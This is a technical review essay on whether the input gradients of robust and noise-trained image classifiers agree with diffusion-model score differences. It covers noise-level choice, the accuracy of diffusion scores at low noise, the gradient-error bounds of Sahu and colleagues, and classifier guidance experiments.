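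A clean image is also an unusual input for the denoiser. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5 in each of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 pixel values has a typical length of 0.5 × √3,072, or about 28, so almost every training input at that noise level is about that far from its clean image. The exact score is defined at the clean image too, but a trained network has to extrapolate to estimate it there.

One can avoid this by adding noise to the image many times and averaging the reference over the noisy copies, but this gives a different quantity. The score difference at x is the gradient of the class's log-probability at x, while the average is the gradient of the mean log-probability over noisy copies of x. In the two-pixel example at σ = 0.5, the score difference is 0.48 and the average is 0.90, because the class is much less certain for some of the copies. The log-odds gradient is 4 with or without averaging,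 because it does not vary with the image in this example.

Averaging works less well for the score itself than for the score difference. At σ = 0.5, the score at a single noisy copy typically has a size of about 2 and a random sign in the empty coordinate. Averaging 100 copies still leaves a random part of about 0.2, while the true value is −0.04. In the score difference, the random part cancels within each copy.

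The classifier's log-probability gradient should be computed from the same inputs as the reference, whether those are the clean image alone or noisy copies of it. If the reference is averaged over noisy copies, the gradient should be averaged over the same copies.

### The matching noise level for noise-trained classifiers

If a classifier was trained with Gaussian noise, the σ used in training is the one to use for the scores. Expected cross-entropy is smallest when the classifier outputs the true probability of each class given its input. Because the input is a noisy image, that probability is p(c | x; σ), the quantity in the Bayes identity. The gradient of the ideal classifier's log-probability therefore equals the score difference at the training σ.

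For these classifiers, the reference has a principled noise level, provided both networks measure σ on the same pixel scale. The match still holds only for the ideal classifier. A trained classifier may have poor gradients, especially at clean images, which are as unusual for it as they are for the denoiser.

For one of the curves described earlier, Srinivas and colleagues varied the training noise on CIFAR-10 but kept the reference at σ = 0.5. Similarity might peak partly because the two noise levels suit each other at that point. If so, changing the reference σ should move the peak.

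Randomized smoothing usually means averaging a classifier's probabilities over noise after training, and its exact reference differs from that of a noise-trained classifier. For example, when the probabilities of the ideal classifier of clean two-pixel images are averaged over noise of σ = 0.5, the positive class has an averaged probability of 0.82 at the point (0.5, 0.01), and the gradient of the log of that probability is 0.59. The ideal noise-trained classifier gives 0.88 and 0.48 at the same point.

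If the classifier was trained with noise and then smoothed, noise is added twice, so the exact reference is a weighted average of the score differences at the noisy copies. Each copy's weight is proportional to the probability of the class at that copy.

### Classifiers that receive denoised images

*DiffAug* (2024) adds a random amount of noise to each training image, applies a single denoising step with a diffusion model, and trains the classifier on the result alongside the original images. With a denoiser in front of the classifier at test time, this raised a vision transformer's certified accuracy on ImageNet from 36.3% to 40.3%. Certified accuracy here is the share of images that the model provably classifies correctly under any L2 attack of up to 0.5.

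The paper also examines the gradient with respect to the noisy image, which passes through the denoiser. By the chain rule, this is the classifier's gradient at the denoised image multiplied by the denoiser's matrix of derivatives. For an ideal denoiser, *DiffAug* proves that

∂D(x, σ)/∂x = Cov(y | x) / σ²

where y is the clean image and Cov(y | x) is the covariance of all the clean images that could lie under the noisy image x. Multiplying by this matrix strengthens the gradient along directions in which plausible clean images differ and suppresses the rest. In the two-pixel example at σ = 0.5, it keeps 92% of the label component and removes the empty component entirely.

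The matrix's singular values measure how much it stretches each direction. Averaged over CIFAR-10 images, they fell from 2.40 for the strongest of the 3,072 directions to 0.10 around the 285th and 0.01 around the 935th. The experiments in *DiffAug* indicate that multiplying by this matrix makes the gradients look meaningful. Such a gradient is a poor test of what the classifier itself has learned, because its agreement with a diffusion score may come from the denoiser in front of the classifier.

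The paper also compares two classifiers for guiding image generation, one that receives the noisy image and one that receives both the noisy image and its denoised version. Because both also receive the noise level, the denoised version adds no information, and the two classifiers have the same ideal output. The second was still more accurate on noisy CIFAR-10 images (57.2% against 54.8%), and its gradients looked more structured. Matching σ therefore determines the target, but trained classifiers can differ in how closely they approximate it.

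None of these results provides a σ for adversarially trained classifiers. The theorem describes a denoiser at a known noise level, and adversarial training involves no Gaussian noise.

### Attack sizes and noise levels

The size of an attack does not convert directly into a noise level, as the two often use different pixel scales. Attack sizes usually refer to pixel values from 0 to 1, while diffusion models typically use −1 to 1. Assuming that the models of Karras and colleagues follow this convention, an L2 attack of 0.5 has a length of 1 on their scale, and noise with σ = 0.5 is about 28 times as long on CIFAR-10. If the models used 0 to 1 instead, the noise would be about 55 times as long as the attack.

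Matching the typical length of the noise to a perturbation of length 1 gives σ = 1/√3,072, or about 0.018. An attack that changes every pixel value by up to 8/255 has a length of up to 3.5 on the −1 to 1 scale, which corresponds to σ = 0.063. By this measure, the noise levels in published comparisons are far too high.

But length is a questionable basis for the comparison, because Gaussian noise spreads over all 3,072 dimensions, while an attacker can put the whole perturbation into the direction to which the classifier is most sensitive. Along that direction, noise with σ = 0.5 typically moves the image by 0.5, and the attack moves it by 1. For a linear classifier, the L2 attack therefore changes the output as much as typical noise with σ = 1 does.

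The two conversions give noise levels of 0.018 and 1 for the same attack, which differ by a factor of 55. Neither shows that the ideal adversarially trained classifier outputs p(c | x; σ) for any σ, because minimizing the worst-case loss is a different task from predicting the labels of noisy images. But the second conversion makes σ = 0.5 seem less extreme than the comparison of lengths does.

### How researchers chose σ, and a better procedure

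Srinivas and colleagues chose σ by how the scores looked, before measuring any similarity, so they did not tune it to increase the similarity. Ganz and colleagues also chose σ by eye.

Choosing the noise level by appearance still risks circularity. Researchers already knew that the gradients of robust classifiers look meaningful to people. If they select a reference because it looks meaningful and measure similarity with a metric designed to match human judgement, some agreement is likely even if the two vectors share little information about the class. The noise level could also affect which classifier appears best aligned, since a higher σ gives a coarser reference and may favour a more robust classifier.

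A sweep over σ would be more informative than a single value. On CIFAR-10, it could run from about 0.01 to 5, with a constant ratio between consecutive values, which covers both conversions of the attack size and the levels chosen by eye. At each σ, researchers should compute the different-image and different-class baselines and the agreement between two diffusion models. Without these, a peak might only show the σ at which all image-derived vectors are smooth or the reference is easiest to estimate.

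Noise-trained classifiers can serve as a control because their correct σ is known. If the method works and each σ is tested on images with that level of noise, a classifier trained at σ = 0.25 should agree best with the reference near 0.25, and one trained at σ = 1 should agree best near 1. This check would make an adversarially trained classifier's curve of similarity against σ easier to interpret. Researchers who need a single σ for the final comparison can choose it on one set of images and report the similarity on another.

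## How accurate diffusion scores are at low noise

A sweep over noise levels is informative only where the diffusion model estimates the score accurately. Evidence so far suggests scores are fairly reliable at σ = 0.5, the level Srinivas and colleagues used on CIFAR-10, and much less reliable below about 0.1. Differences between scores are less reliable than the scores themselves, and no published study appears to have measured their accuracy on photographs.

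### How small denoising errors grow

Converting a denoised image into a score involves dividing by σ², so an error of δ in the image becomes an error of δ/σ² in the score. For δ = 0.001, the score error is 0.004 at σ = 0.5 and 10 at σ = 0.01. In the two-pixel example, the true score differences at these levels were 0.48 and 0.14. The error is less than 1% of the true difference at σ = 0.5, but about 70 times the true difference at σ = 0.01.

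At σ = 0.01, the denoiser would have to be accurate to within 0.0000014 to keep the error below a tenth of the difference. Neighbouring brightness values in an ordinary 8-bit image, scaled from −1 to 1, are 0.0078 apart, more than 5,000 times as much. At σ = 0.5, an error of 0.012, or one and a half brightness steps, would be small enough.

Assuming a fixed δ somewhat overstates the score error at low noise, because a denoiser makes smaller errors when there is less noise to remove. Karras and colleagues design their denoiser so that, at low noise, it returns the noisy image almost unchanged, plus the raw network output multiplied by roughly σ. At σ = 0.01, an error of 0.01 in the raw output then causes a denoising error of only 0.0001. Dividing by σ² still gives a score error of 1, seven times the true difference. At σ = 0.5, the same raw error gives a score error of 0.014, or 3% of the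 difference.

Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, derive what denoising errors can do to the density that a diffusion model implies. They measure the distance between the true and the implied density by the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL), which is zero only when the two are equal:

KL ≤ ∫ [MSE(D, σ) − MSE(D\*, σ)] σ⁻³ dσ

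Here MSE is the expected squared denoising error and D\* is the best possible denoiser. In this bound, the same excess error counts 125,000 times as much at σ = 0.01 as at σ = 0.5.

### Training near zero noise

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2024) show in *Tackling the Singularities at the Endpoints of Time Intervals in Diffusion Models* that, for a finite training set, the last step of generation collapses onto a single training image as the noise approaches zero. They call this singularity an inherent property of diffusion models and note that most implementations leave out a small interval next to zero.

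The networks can also become irregular near zero noise. Many of them predict the added noise and take as input a time t, which a fixed schedule converts into the noise level σ. *Lipschitz Singularities in Diffusion Models* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2023) proves that under the common schedules, the derivative of such a network with respect to t grows without limit as t approaches zero, because σ rises infinitely steeply there. For instance, if σ = √(2t), moving t from 0 to 0.0001 takes σ from 0 to 0.014. The network therefore has to change very quickly with t, but trained networks tend to vary smoothly.

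They found the same steepness in a network trained on FFHQ, a collection of face photographs. To reduce it, they gave the network one shared value of t for each of several short ranges of low noise. In one test, a small perturbation of the input changed the original network's predicted clean image 42% more than the modified network's.

The theorem is about the time variable, so it does not show that the score estimate changes abruptly with the pixel values. It also assumes that the score exists at zero noise, which is doubtful for images near a thin manifold. It does not cover the models of Karras and colleagues, which use σ itself as the time variable.

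A different weakness of those models is that very few of their training examples have low noise. Karras and colleagues draw the logarithm of σ from a Gaussian with mean −1.2 and standard deviation 1.2. About two thirds of the training examples therefore have a σ between 0.1 and 1, but only 0.23% have a σ below 0.01. The lowest σ they use to generate images is 0.002, and about one training example in 70,000 lies below it.

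The loss weighting does not make up for this. At low noise, the weight on the squared denoising error grows as 1/σ², but weighting all score errors equally would require 1/σ⁴. A squared score error of a given size therefore counts about 5,000 times less at σ = 0.01 than at σ = 0.5, before accounting for the scarcity of examples.

Karras and colleagues deliberately focused training on intermediate noise levels, because only there did they see a substantial drop in the loss after training. They describe detecting the tiny noise component at very low levels as "both difficult and irrelevant". *Evaluating the design space of diffusion-based generative models* (2024) gives a theoretical reason for the difficulty. If a network outputs the score, multiplying that output by −σ gives its prediction of the noise, scaled to unit variance. For any fixed network, this prediction shrinks to zero as the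 noise level σ does, so the error cannot fall much below the size of the noise itself.

At σ = 0.01, the tiny noise component is what matters for a reference direction, although it is fair to call it "irrelevant" to generating images. At σ = 0.002, even the exact score may not be useful. Neighbouring brightness values in 8-bit images are then almost four standard deviations of the noise apart, so the best denoiser mostly rounds each pixel to the nearest value, which has nothing to do with classes.

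### Two models trained on different faces

For photographs, the best available evidence is that separately trained models agree. Kadkhodaie and colleagues trained two denoisers on non-overlapping sets of celebrity photographs from CelebA, shrunk to 80 by 80 pixels. With 100 or fewer images per set, each network reproduced its own training images, but with 100,000 per set, the two networks generated nearly identical new faces from the same starting noise. A denoiser trained on 100,000 images also had the same average error on training and test images at every noise level, so it was no longer overfitting.

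They concluded that the two networks had learned nearly the same score, but the cosine similarities they report compare generated images, not scores. They also stopped generation at σ = 0.05 on pixel values from 0 to 1, so these similarities provide no direct evidence about lower noise.

In *Diffusion models under low-noise regime*, Pavlova and Wei (2025) trained pairs of models on separate, equally sized sets of greyscale CelebA images. They reproduced the earlier finding that such models agree when they start from pure noise. They then added a known amount of noise to 200 photographs, had both models denoise each one step by step, and compared the directions of the two models' steps.

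The directions agreed closely at σ = 1, but the agreement weakened as the noise decreased, and the cosine similarity was only about 0.55 at σ = 0.001. During denoising, the distance between the two models' images shrank when the initial noise was high and grew when it was low. The outputs looked similar at every noise level.

A single model also denoised poorly at low noise. Pavlova and Wei found that denoising brought images much closer to the clean originals when there was a lot of noise, but barely closer at σ = 0.05. Below that, it moved them further away. The results were about the same for training and test images. In contrast, a model trained on only 100 images restored those images almost perfectly but made unseen ones worse.

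They also tested for memorization by adding noise to an image, denoising it, and then repeating both steps. At σ = 0.1, the noise moved an image by about 8.1, but a model trained on ten images returned almost the same output both times, with the two outputs about 0.3 apart. The score of such a model points at individual training images. The model trained on 100,000 images showed no such fixed points.

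If Pavlova and Wei kept the pixel scale of Kadkhodaie and colleagues, doubling their noise levels makes them comparable to those of Karras and colleagues. The cosine of 0.55 then corresponds to σ = 0.002, and denoising stops helping below about σ = 0.1. The usual reference level of 0.5 corresponds to 0.25 on Pavlova and Wei's scale, where the two models should agree well. The levels that match attacks in length, 0.018 and 0.063, are in the range where denoising did more harm than good.

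Two features of the experiment may make the result look worse than it would for a typical reference model. First, the two models start from the same image but then each continues from its own output, so part of their disagreement may come from different inputs. Second, the main networks minimised the plain squared error of the denoised image. At σ = 0.001, a denoiser that does nothing has a squared error of only 0.000001 per pixel, so improving on it hardly changes the training loss.

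The results from Pavlova and Wei's second kind of network support the latter explanation. They trained it to predict the score, as Song and Ermon did, which gives low noise far more weight. Pairs of these networks still diverged at low noise, but by less.

### Errors against a known score

Because two models can agree and both be wrong, Pavlova and Wei also used mixtures of two-dimensional Gaussians, whose exact scores are easy to compute. They trained three kinds of network on 100,000 points from each mixture.

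- When the Gaussians were round and well separated, all the networks had small errors.
- When the Gaussians were long and thin, the denoiser trained on squared error failed to follow their shape, especially in the sparse tails. The two kinds of network trained on scores were considerably more accurate.
- When twelve elongated Gaussians formed a spiral, every network cut straight across towards the centre instead of following the curve.

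These are large errors for a two-dimensional problem with so much data. Pavlova and Wei infer that diffusion models are unlikely to capture the local structure of faces, which is surely more complicated. That inference is reasonable, although image networks have built-in assumptions that help with photographs but not with a spiral.

Their results in 100 dimensions suggest that agreement between models is not a reliable sign of accuracy. Pairs of models disagreed least on elongated Gaussians and most on round ones, even though errors in two dimensions were largest on the elongated ones. Elongated shapes may lead two networks to the same solution whether or not it is correct.

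Kadkhodaie and colleagues found a shared error of this kind in image networks. They trained a denoiser on 100,000 pictures of a disk that varied in position, size and brightness, which form a curved five-dimensional manifold. At low noise, the best denoiser keeps only the changes along those five directions. The network also kept some of the noise in other directions, with wave-like patterns along the edge of the disk and across the background. The number of extra directions increased as the noise decreased.

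A rough calculation shows why this could matter for score differences in particular. If the network left the noise untouched in five directions where the exact score removes it, its score error would have a typical length of √5/σ, or 224 at σ = 0.01. The cosine with the exact score would still be above 0.999, because the score also has to remove noise in almost 6,400 other directions. A cosine this high is therefore compatible with an error far longer than a score difference.

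### What an agreement of 0.55 allows

If two references have independent, equally large errors and an agreement of 0.55, the ceiling formula gives even a perfect classifier gradient a cosine of only √0.55, or about 0.74, with either reference. Each error would be about 90% as long as the true score.

This ceiling applies to the score itself. Pavlova and Wei could not measure score differences because their models had no class labels. The ceiling for a difference depends on how much of the error cancels in the subtraction. Suppose the true difference is a tenth as long as the score. If the errors of the conditional and unconditional estimates are unrelated, the ceiling falls to 0.08. If those errors have a cosine of 0.99 with each other, it is 0.62. A comparison would be pointless at 0.08 but could still be useful at 0.62.

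### Larger datasets, ensembles and theorems

These findings come from modest networks and small grey images of faces, so they may not hold for the best diffusion models. Pavlova and Wei concede that their results may not transfer to other kinds of images. Larger networks with a better-weighted loss will probably be more accurate at low noise, but how much more is unknown. The cosine of 0.74 reported earlier for CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.01 does not establish how accurate they are, because it compares a network with the exact score of its noised training set, which a network that generalises should not match.

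More data helps up to a point. With 1,000 images or fewer per model, the cosine at σ ≤ 0.01 fell towards zero. With 10,000 or more, the lowest cosine levelled off at about 0.55 to 0.60, and a further tenfold increase in data made little difference. More images alone therefore seem unlikely to make the scores accurate at low noise for this network and loss.

Averaging the scores of several models could also raise the ceiling. If five models had independent errors of the size calculated above, averaging would raise it from 0.74 to 0.93. In practice, the gain appears to be much smaller. *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (Razafindralambo, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proves that adding models to an average never worsens the expected score-matching loss, provided the models are statistically interchangeable. In its experiment, averaging five CIFAR-10 models lowered the loss only from 0.0284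 to 0.0280, a change no larger than the variation between measurements.

Most of that loss is scatter in the training targets, which no model can remove, so even a small drop could remove a large part of the avoidable error. But the loss covers all noise levels, so an improvement at σ = 0.01 could easily be too small to notice in it. All five models had the same architecture and training images, and averaging does not remove errors they share.

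Theoretical guarantees for diffusion models offer limited reassurance about the score at a single image. Liang, Huang and Chen (2025), in *Low-dimensional adaptation of diffusion models*, prove that the number of steps needed to generate accurate samples grows with the intrinsic dimension of the data, not with the number of pixels. They cite an estimate that ImageNet images, which have 150,528 pixel values, have an intrinsic dimension of at most 43. The result holds for exact scores and degrades gradually as the scores get worse. It guarantees that the samples have nearly the right distribution, but not that the score has the right direction at a particular image. They also prove that estimators based on kernels, a classical smoothing method, can reach the required accuracy, but they do not prove this for trained neural networks.

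### What low-noise scores leave out

Even an exact score at low noise contains little information about how common different kinds of images are. In the one-pixel example, suppose the share of white images rises from 50% to 90%. At x = 0.8 and σ = 0.5, the unconditional score rises only from 0.79 to 0.80. At σ = 2, it rises from −0.15 to 0.02, because the black image has much more weight in the average at this noise level.

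*Diffusion-based Denoising Beats Vanilla Score Matching in Parameter Estimation* (Lütke Schwienhorst, Klein and Lederer, 2026) studies this effect for a mixture of two Gaussians with known positions and unknown weights. When the Gaussians are far apart, changing the weight of one from 1% to 99% barely changes the score, except in a region that contains practically no data. The paper's error bound for estimating the weights from the clean-data score alone gets worse as the distance grows. Using scores at many noise levels can avoid this.

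In *Diffusion models recover accurate mixture weights despite score function insensitivity*, Dennehy, Muthukumar and colleagues (2026) attribute the improvement to intermediate noise levels, where the two groups overlap and the score depends on each group's share of the data. Scores at those levels let a diffusion model generate the groups in the right proportions.

A diffusion model that gets the proportions of the groups in the data slightly wrong can still provide a good reference score at low noise. But a classifier whose gradients match that score near the data may still have the wrong class probabilities, because the information about proportions lies in the nearly empty regions between the groups.

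### Why good images are weak evidence

A model can generate convincing photographs even if its scores are inaccurate at low noise, because generating an image does not amplify denoising errors the way computing a score does. A denoising error of δ becomes an error of δ/σ² in the score. The sampler of Karras and colleagues multiplies the score by σ and by the step size, which shrinks with σ, so the error changes the image by at most δ in a single simple step.

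If a denoiser returned its input unchanged below σ = 0.01, the finished image would contain leftover noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, or 1.3 brightness steps, which few people would notice. But the denoiser's score estimate below that level would be zero, so it would provide no reference direction.

Low noise levels have some effect on image quality. Karras and colleagues obtained better images by taking shorter steps near the lowest noise level, and they suggest that errors there have a large impact. Still, the usual quality measures do not track the accuracy of the score. In an experiment by Razafindralambo and colleagues, the average of five CIFAR-10 models had a slightly lower loss than the individual models but a worse Fréchet Inception Distance, 4.98 compared with an average of 4.79 for the individual models. During training, the loss fell quickly and then stagnated while the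 distance kept improving. Adding random errors to the score changed the distance unpredictably.

Dennehy and colleagues give an example in which diffusion models generate good images but in the wrong proportions. They trained the models on compressed versions of handwritten ones and eights, 40% of them ones. With a standard noise schedule, the share of ones among the generated digits had a relative error of at most 1%. With a schedule designed to skimp on the informative noise levels, the relative error was 31%, but the digits looked about as good.

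### A check with two models

Researchers can measure the reliability of a reference before they use it, by training two diffusion models and comparing them as follows.

1. Split the training images into two halves with the same number of images per class, and train one model on each half, with class labels and a "no class" label.
2. Take test images that neither model has seen. At each σ, add noise once and give both models exactly the same noisy image. If the classifier will receive clean images, compare the models on clean images too.
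3. Compute the cosine between the two scores and, separately, the cosine between the two score differences. Report the second both for the correct class and for other classes.
4. Convert each average cosine into a ceiling, and leave out the noise levels at which the ceiling is too low to tell good classifiers from bad ones.

The two models should preferably have different architectures. *On the Anisotropy of Score-Based Generative Models* (2025) supports the finding of Kadkhodaie and colleagues that convolutional networks favour wave-like patterns, but reports that a transformer does not appear to share this tendency. A convolutional network and a transformer are therefore less likely to make the same mistakes.

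Splitting CIFAR-10 leaves only 25,000 images per model, which probably makes the agreement lower than it would be for two models trained on separate full-size datasets. Training both on all 50,000 images probably makes the agreement too high, because the models share errors. Reporting both results would give a rough range.

Researchers could look for errors that the two models still share by training the same two architectures on artificial images with a known score, including classes with elongated and curved shapes, and measuring the error in the score difference directly.

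## Why an accurate classifier can disagree with an exact reference

A low cosine would be hard to interpret even if the diffusion model had no errors, because a classifier can output almost exactly the true class probabilities and still have an input gradient that points the wrong way. Ordinary training depends on the probabilities themselves and does not directly constrain how they change between slightly different images, which is what determines the gradient. In theory, a sufficiently smooth classifier does not have this problem, which is a reason to expect better gradients from robust classifiers.

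### A ripple in the probabilities

A classifier's expected cross-entropy is the sum of the label uncertainty that remains even for the Bayes-optimal classifier and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, averaged over images, between the true class probabilities and the classifier's. With enough data, training can bring this divergence close to zero. Sahu and colleagues proved that the error in the log-probability gradient need not disappear as a result.

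The counterexample multiplies the true probability of a class by 1 + δ sin(n x₁), where x₁ is one component of the input, δ is the height of the ripple and n is its frequency. The other classes' probabilities shift slightly so that the total stays at one. The ripple adds about nδ cos(n x₁) to the log-probability gradient. For a low ripple, the divergence is proportional to δ² and hardly depends on the frequency, but the squared gradient error is proportional to (nδ)². A low ripple with a high enough frequency therefore has a tiny divergence and a large gradient error.

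In the one-pixel example, white has a probability of 0.961 at x = 0.4 and σ = 0.5, and the gradient of its log-probability is 0.31. Multiplying the probability by 1 + 0.001 sin(1000x) changes it by less than 0.001 but adds to the gradient a term that oscillates between −1 and 1. The gradient then has the wrong sign at about 40% of the pixel values near x = 0.4. The peaks of the sine term are closer together than adjacent brightness values in an 8-bit image.

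Sahu and colleagues measured the effect on random inputs with 50 components, where the true probability of the class rises from 0.2 to 0.8 along the first component. With a ripple of size δ = 1/n, raising n from 10 to 1,000 lowered the divergence from about 2×10⁻³ to 2×10⁻⁷, but the gradient's mean squared error stayed near 0.34. The true gradient's mean squared length is only about 0.18, so the error is typically longer than the gradient. With a larger ripple, δ = 1/√n, the same increase in n raised the mean squared error from about 4 to 300 while the divergence fell.

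Among ripples of four heights compared at matched levels of divergence, the gradient error was smallest for δ = 1/n², where the slope shrinks as n grows, and much larger for heights at which the slope increases. Two classifiers with equally accurate probabilities can therefore have very different gradients.

The construction works whenever some images leave the class uncertain. Gaussian noise guarantees this because it makes every class density positive everywhere. So even a classifier trained on noised images, for which the correct reference σ is known, could have such a ripple.

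### What smoothness guarantees

Sahu and colleagues then prove that a small divergence does guarantee a small gradient error if the classifier is about as smooth as the true probabilities. Let p̂ be the classifier's probability, ε² its average divergence from the truth at noise level σ, d the number of pixel values and p(c) the share of class c. Averaged over noisy images of that class,

E‖∇ log p(c | x; σ) − ∇ log p̂(c | x; σ)‖² ≤ C ε (d + logarithmic terms) / (σ² p(c))

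where C is a constant. For a given class, the squared gradient error is therefore at most of order dε/σ², up to logarithmic factors. The paper's noise process also shrinks the images, but undoing the shrinking leaves the bound in this form.

Some of the theorem's conditions are easy to meet: pixel values must be bounded, the class must occur in the data, and the divergence must be at most p(c)²/2. The conditions on the classifier's log-probability are harder to meet. It must have two continuous derivatives, its gradient must not be too long, and the sum of its second derivatives, a measure of curvature, must not be too large. The true log-probabilities stay within the same limits because the noise smooths them.

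In the proof, let u be the true log-probability minus the classifier's. Integration by parts turns the average of ‖∇u‖² into an average of u times a factor containing first and second derivatives. The average size of u is at most of order ε, and the smoothness conditions keep the other factor at order d/σ². A fine ripple breaks this argument because its curvature, or second derivative, grows as n²δ, so the factor can be very large even when u is tiny.

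The guarantee improves slowly with accuracy. The squared gradient error is bounded by the square root of the divergence, so the divergence must be 16 times smaller to halve the bound on the error's typical length. Sahu and colleagues show that this square-root dependence cannot be improved. In their example, the label is a coin toss unrelated to the image, so the true gradient is zero. The classifier has a ripple with height proportional to ε and frequency 1/√ε. Its curvature stays bounded and its divergence is of order ε², but its squared gradient error is of order ε.

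The bound is too loose to certify the gradients of a real image classifier. For CIFAR-10 with ten equally common classes, σ = 0.5 and a divergence of 0.0025, it allows a gradient error with a typical length of 78 if we set the unknown constant to 1 and drop the logarithmic terms. The whole score of a noisy image has a length of at most about 111 at this noise level, and the score difference is probably much shorter. Sahu and colleagues also caution that typical deep networks may not satisfy the limits on the gradient and curvature.

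Their other experiments are consistent with the theorem but do not test it on a difficult case. In one, with two Gaussian classes in 50 dimensions, the classifier was a mixture of two Gaussians fitted to between 200 and 5,000 training points. Both the divergence and the gradient error fell at all four noise levels as the number of points grew. This case is easy because the classifier is smooth by construction and can represent the true distribution exactly.

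The other experiment uses noisy handwritten digits and two networks that differ only in their activation functions, the nonlinear functions applied inside the network. One network uses smooth functions (GELU and tanh), and the other uses functions with sharp corners (ReLU and Hardtanh). They had almost equal accuracy (86.7% and 86.1%) and cross-entropy (0.4013 and 0.4018), but the smooth network had much smaller gradients and less curvature. When each network guided a diffusion model, a separate classifier recognised the intended digit more often in the images generated with the smooth network's guidance.

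This comparison is useful because accuracy can hardly explain the difference. But it involves only one pair of networks, and nobody knows the true gradient for handwritten digits, so it doesn't show directly that the smooth network's gradient was closer to the true one.

### What this implies for robust classifiers

Robust training favours smooth classifiers, so the theorem suggests a reason why their gradients might agree better with scores. This is an inference, as Sahu and colleagues tested no adversarially trained networks. How well it holds probably depends on the kind of robust training:

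- Gradient-norm regularization penalises the ripple's slope directly. A ripple with δ = 0.001 and n = 1,000 adds about 0.5 to the average squared length of the log-probability gradient.
- Adversarial training penalises the ripple's height. An attacker who can reach the nearest trough raises the loss by about 0.001. On ordinary inputs with a class probability of one half, the same ripple raises the expected loss by only 0.00000025. Adversarial training therefore discourages the ripple far more than ordinary training does, but the penalty is still small.
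- Randomized smoothing averages the ripple away. With noise of σ = 0.5, it removes almost all of a ripple with n = 10, and finer ripples disappear even more completely.
- Training with noise, without averaging afterwards, gives no such protection, because the counterexample already applies to classifiers of noisy images.

The theorem requires accurate probabilities as well as smoothness. A strongly robust classifier may be very smooth, but robust training can push its probabilities away from the true ones. This may also explain the rise and fall in similarity that Srinivas and colleagues observed. As robust training gets stronger, similarity may rise at first because fine errors in the gradient shrink, then fall because the probabilities become less accurate.

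Researchers could check whether a ripple causes a low cosine by averaging the classifier's gradient over copies of the image with very slight noise added. Averaging over noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 would remove almost all of a ripple with n = 1,000 but would barely affect a gradient that varies slowly. If the cosine with the reference rose sharply, fine irregularities would be a likely cause of the disagreement. If it stayed low, the classifier's probabilities would be a more likely cause, provided the reference was accurate.

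### Training the gradient directly

Inaccurate gradients also arise without an artificial ripple, as Chao, Sun and colleagues found in *Denoising Likelihood Score Matching for Conditional Score-based Data Generation* (2022). They trained a small classifier on noisy points from two interlocking crescents in a plane, for which they could calculate the exact gradients. As training continued, the cross-entropy loss fell but the gradient error rose.

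Their remedy, *denoising likelihood score matching*, trains the gradient as well as the probabilities. It adds the following term to the cross-entropy:

½ E‖∇ log p̂(c | x; σ) + s(x) − (y − x)/σ²‖²

Here y is the clean image, x is its noisy copy, c is its class and s(x) is the unconditional score from a pretrained diffusion model. The last part, (y − x)/σ², is the target of denoising score matching. For images of class c, this target averages to the conditional score. The best possible gradient is therefore the conditional score minus s(x).

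On the crescents, the average length of the gradient error fell from 0.190 to 0.052 for one class and from 0.181 to 0.052 for the other. Chao and colleagues averaged these errors evenly over a region of the plane, including places with little data. Cross-entropy hardly constrains the classifier in those places, so errors at typical data points may have been smaller.

The true gradient is unknown for photographs, so only the effect on generated images could be measured. The Fréchet Inception Distance improved from 4.10 to 2.25 on CIFAR-10 and from 4.52 to 3.86 on CIFAR-100. The classification accuracy score, which is the accuracy on real images of a new classifier trained only on generated ones, rose from 0.38 to 0.58 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.15 to 0.28 on CIFAR-100, so the generated images contained more correct class information.

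With this method, the classifier learns to offset any error in s(x), because the loss depends only on the sum of s(x) and the classifier's gradient. This helps when generating images with the same diffusion model, but it makes the classifier's own gradient less accurate. The classifier is also no longer independent of that diffusion model, so a separately trained diffusion model would be a better reference.

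### Generating images as a second test

Classifier guidance is another way to test a gradient. The generator multiplies the classifier's log-probability gradient by a strength s and adds the result to the unconditional score. If both vectors are exact and s = 1, their sum is the conditional score by the Bayes identity, and the generator produces images of the chosen class in the right proportions. Sahu and colleagues extend their theorem to this setting and bound the error in the distribution of generated images by the errors in the score and the gradient, plus the error from using finitely many steps and an approximate starting distribution.

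In *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance*, an early study of robust classifiers in this role, Kawar, Ganz and Elad (2022) trained a classifier on noisy 128 by 128 pixel ImageNet images. They attacked each image during training, with an L2 limit of 0.5, and stopped the attack as soon as it fooled the network, since a full attack on very noisy images could overwhelm the classifier early in training. They compared this classifier with an ordinary one trained on noisy images. In the table, precision is the share of generated images that resemble real ones, and recall is the share of real images that the generator covers.

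| Guidance | Fréchet Inception Distance | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.91 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Ordinary classifier | 2.97 | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| Robust classifier | 2.85 | 0.82 | 0.56 |

The robust classifier's advantage was small by these measures, but human raters more often preferred its images. Kawar and colleagues showed raters 200 pairs of images made from the same starting noise. More raters preferred the robust classifier's image in 61.5% of the pairs and the ordinary classifier's in 31.5%. On CIFAR-10, the gap nearly vanished, with best distances of 7.58 for the robust classifier and 7.62 for the ordinary one, compared with 7.67 without guidance.

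Kawar and colleagues motivated the robust classifier partly by the shift that softmax cancels. But guidance uses the gradient of the log-probability, which the shift does not change. The ripple better explains poor guidance because it does change the log-probability.

They also found that s = 1 worked best for the robust classifier and s = 0.5 for the ordinary one, and took this as agreement with theory. That is doubtful, because their diffusion model already received the class label. With an exact conditional score, the correct strength would be s = 0, and adding an exact classifier gradient at s = 1 would count the evidence for the class twice. Their experiment shows that the robust gradient is better for sharpening images, not that it is more accurate.

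Classifiers trained only on clean images are much worse at guiding diffusion than those trained on noisy images. *Diffusion Classifier Guidance for Non-robust Classifiers* (Vaeth, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) compares one of each on labelling CelebA faces as female or not. It calls the classifier trained on noisy images "robust", which here does not mean adversarially trained. The other classifier's accuracy fell to chance within the first quarter of the noise steps, and its gradient changed much more between neighbouring steps than the robust classifier's did. Using that gradient directly for guidance pushed the images so far off course that none of the samples were usable.

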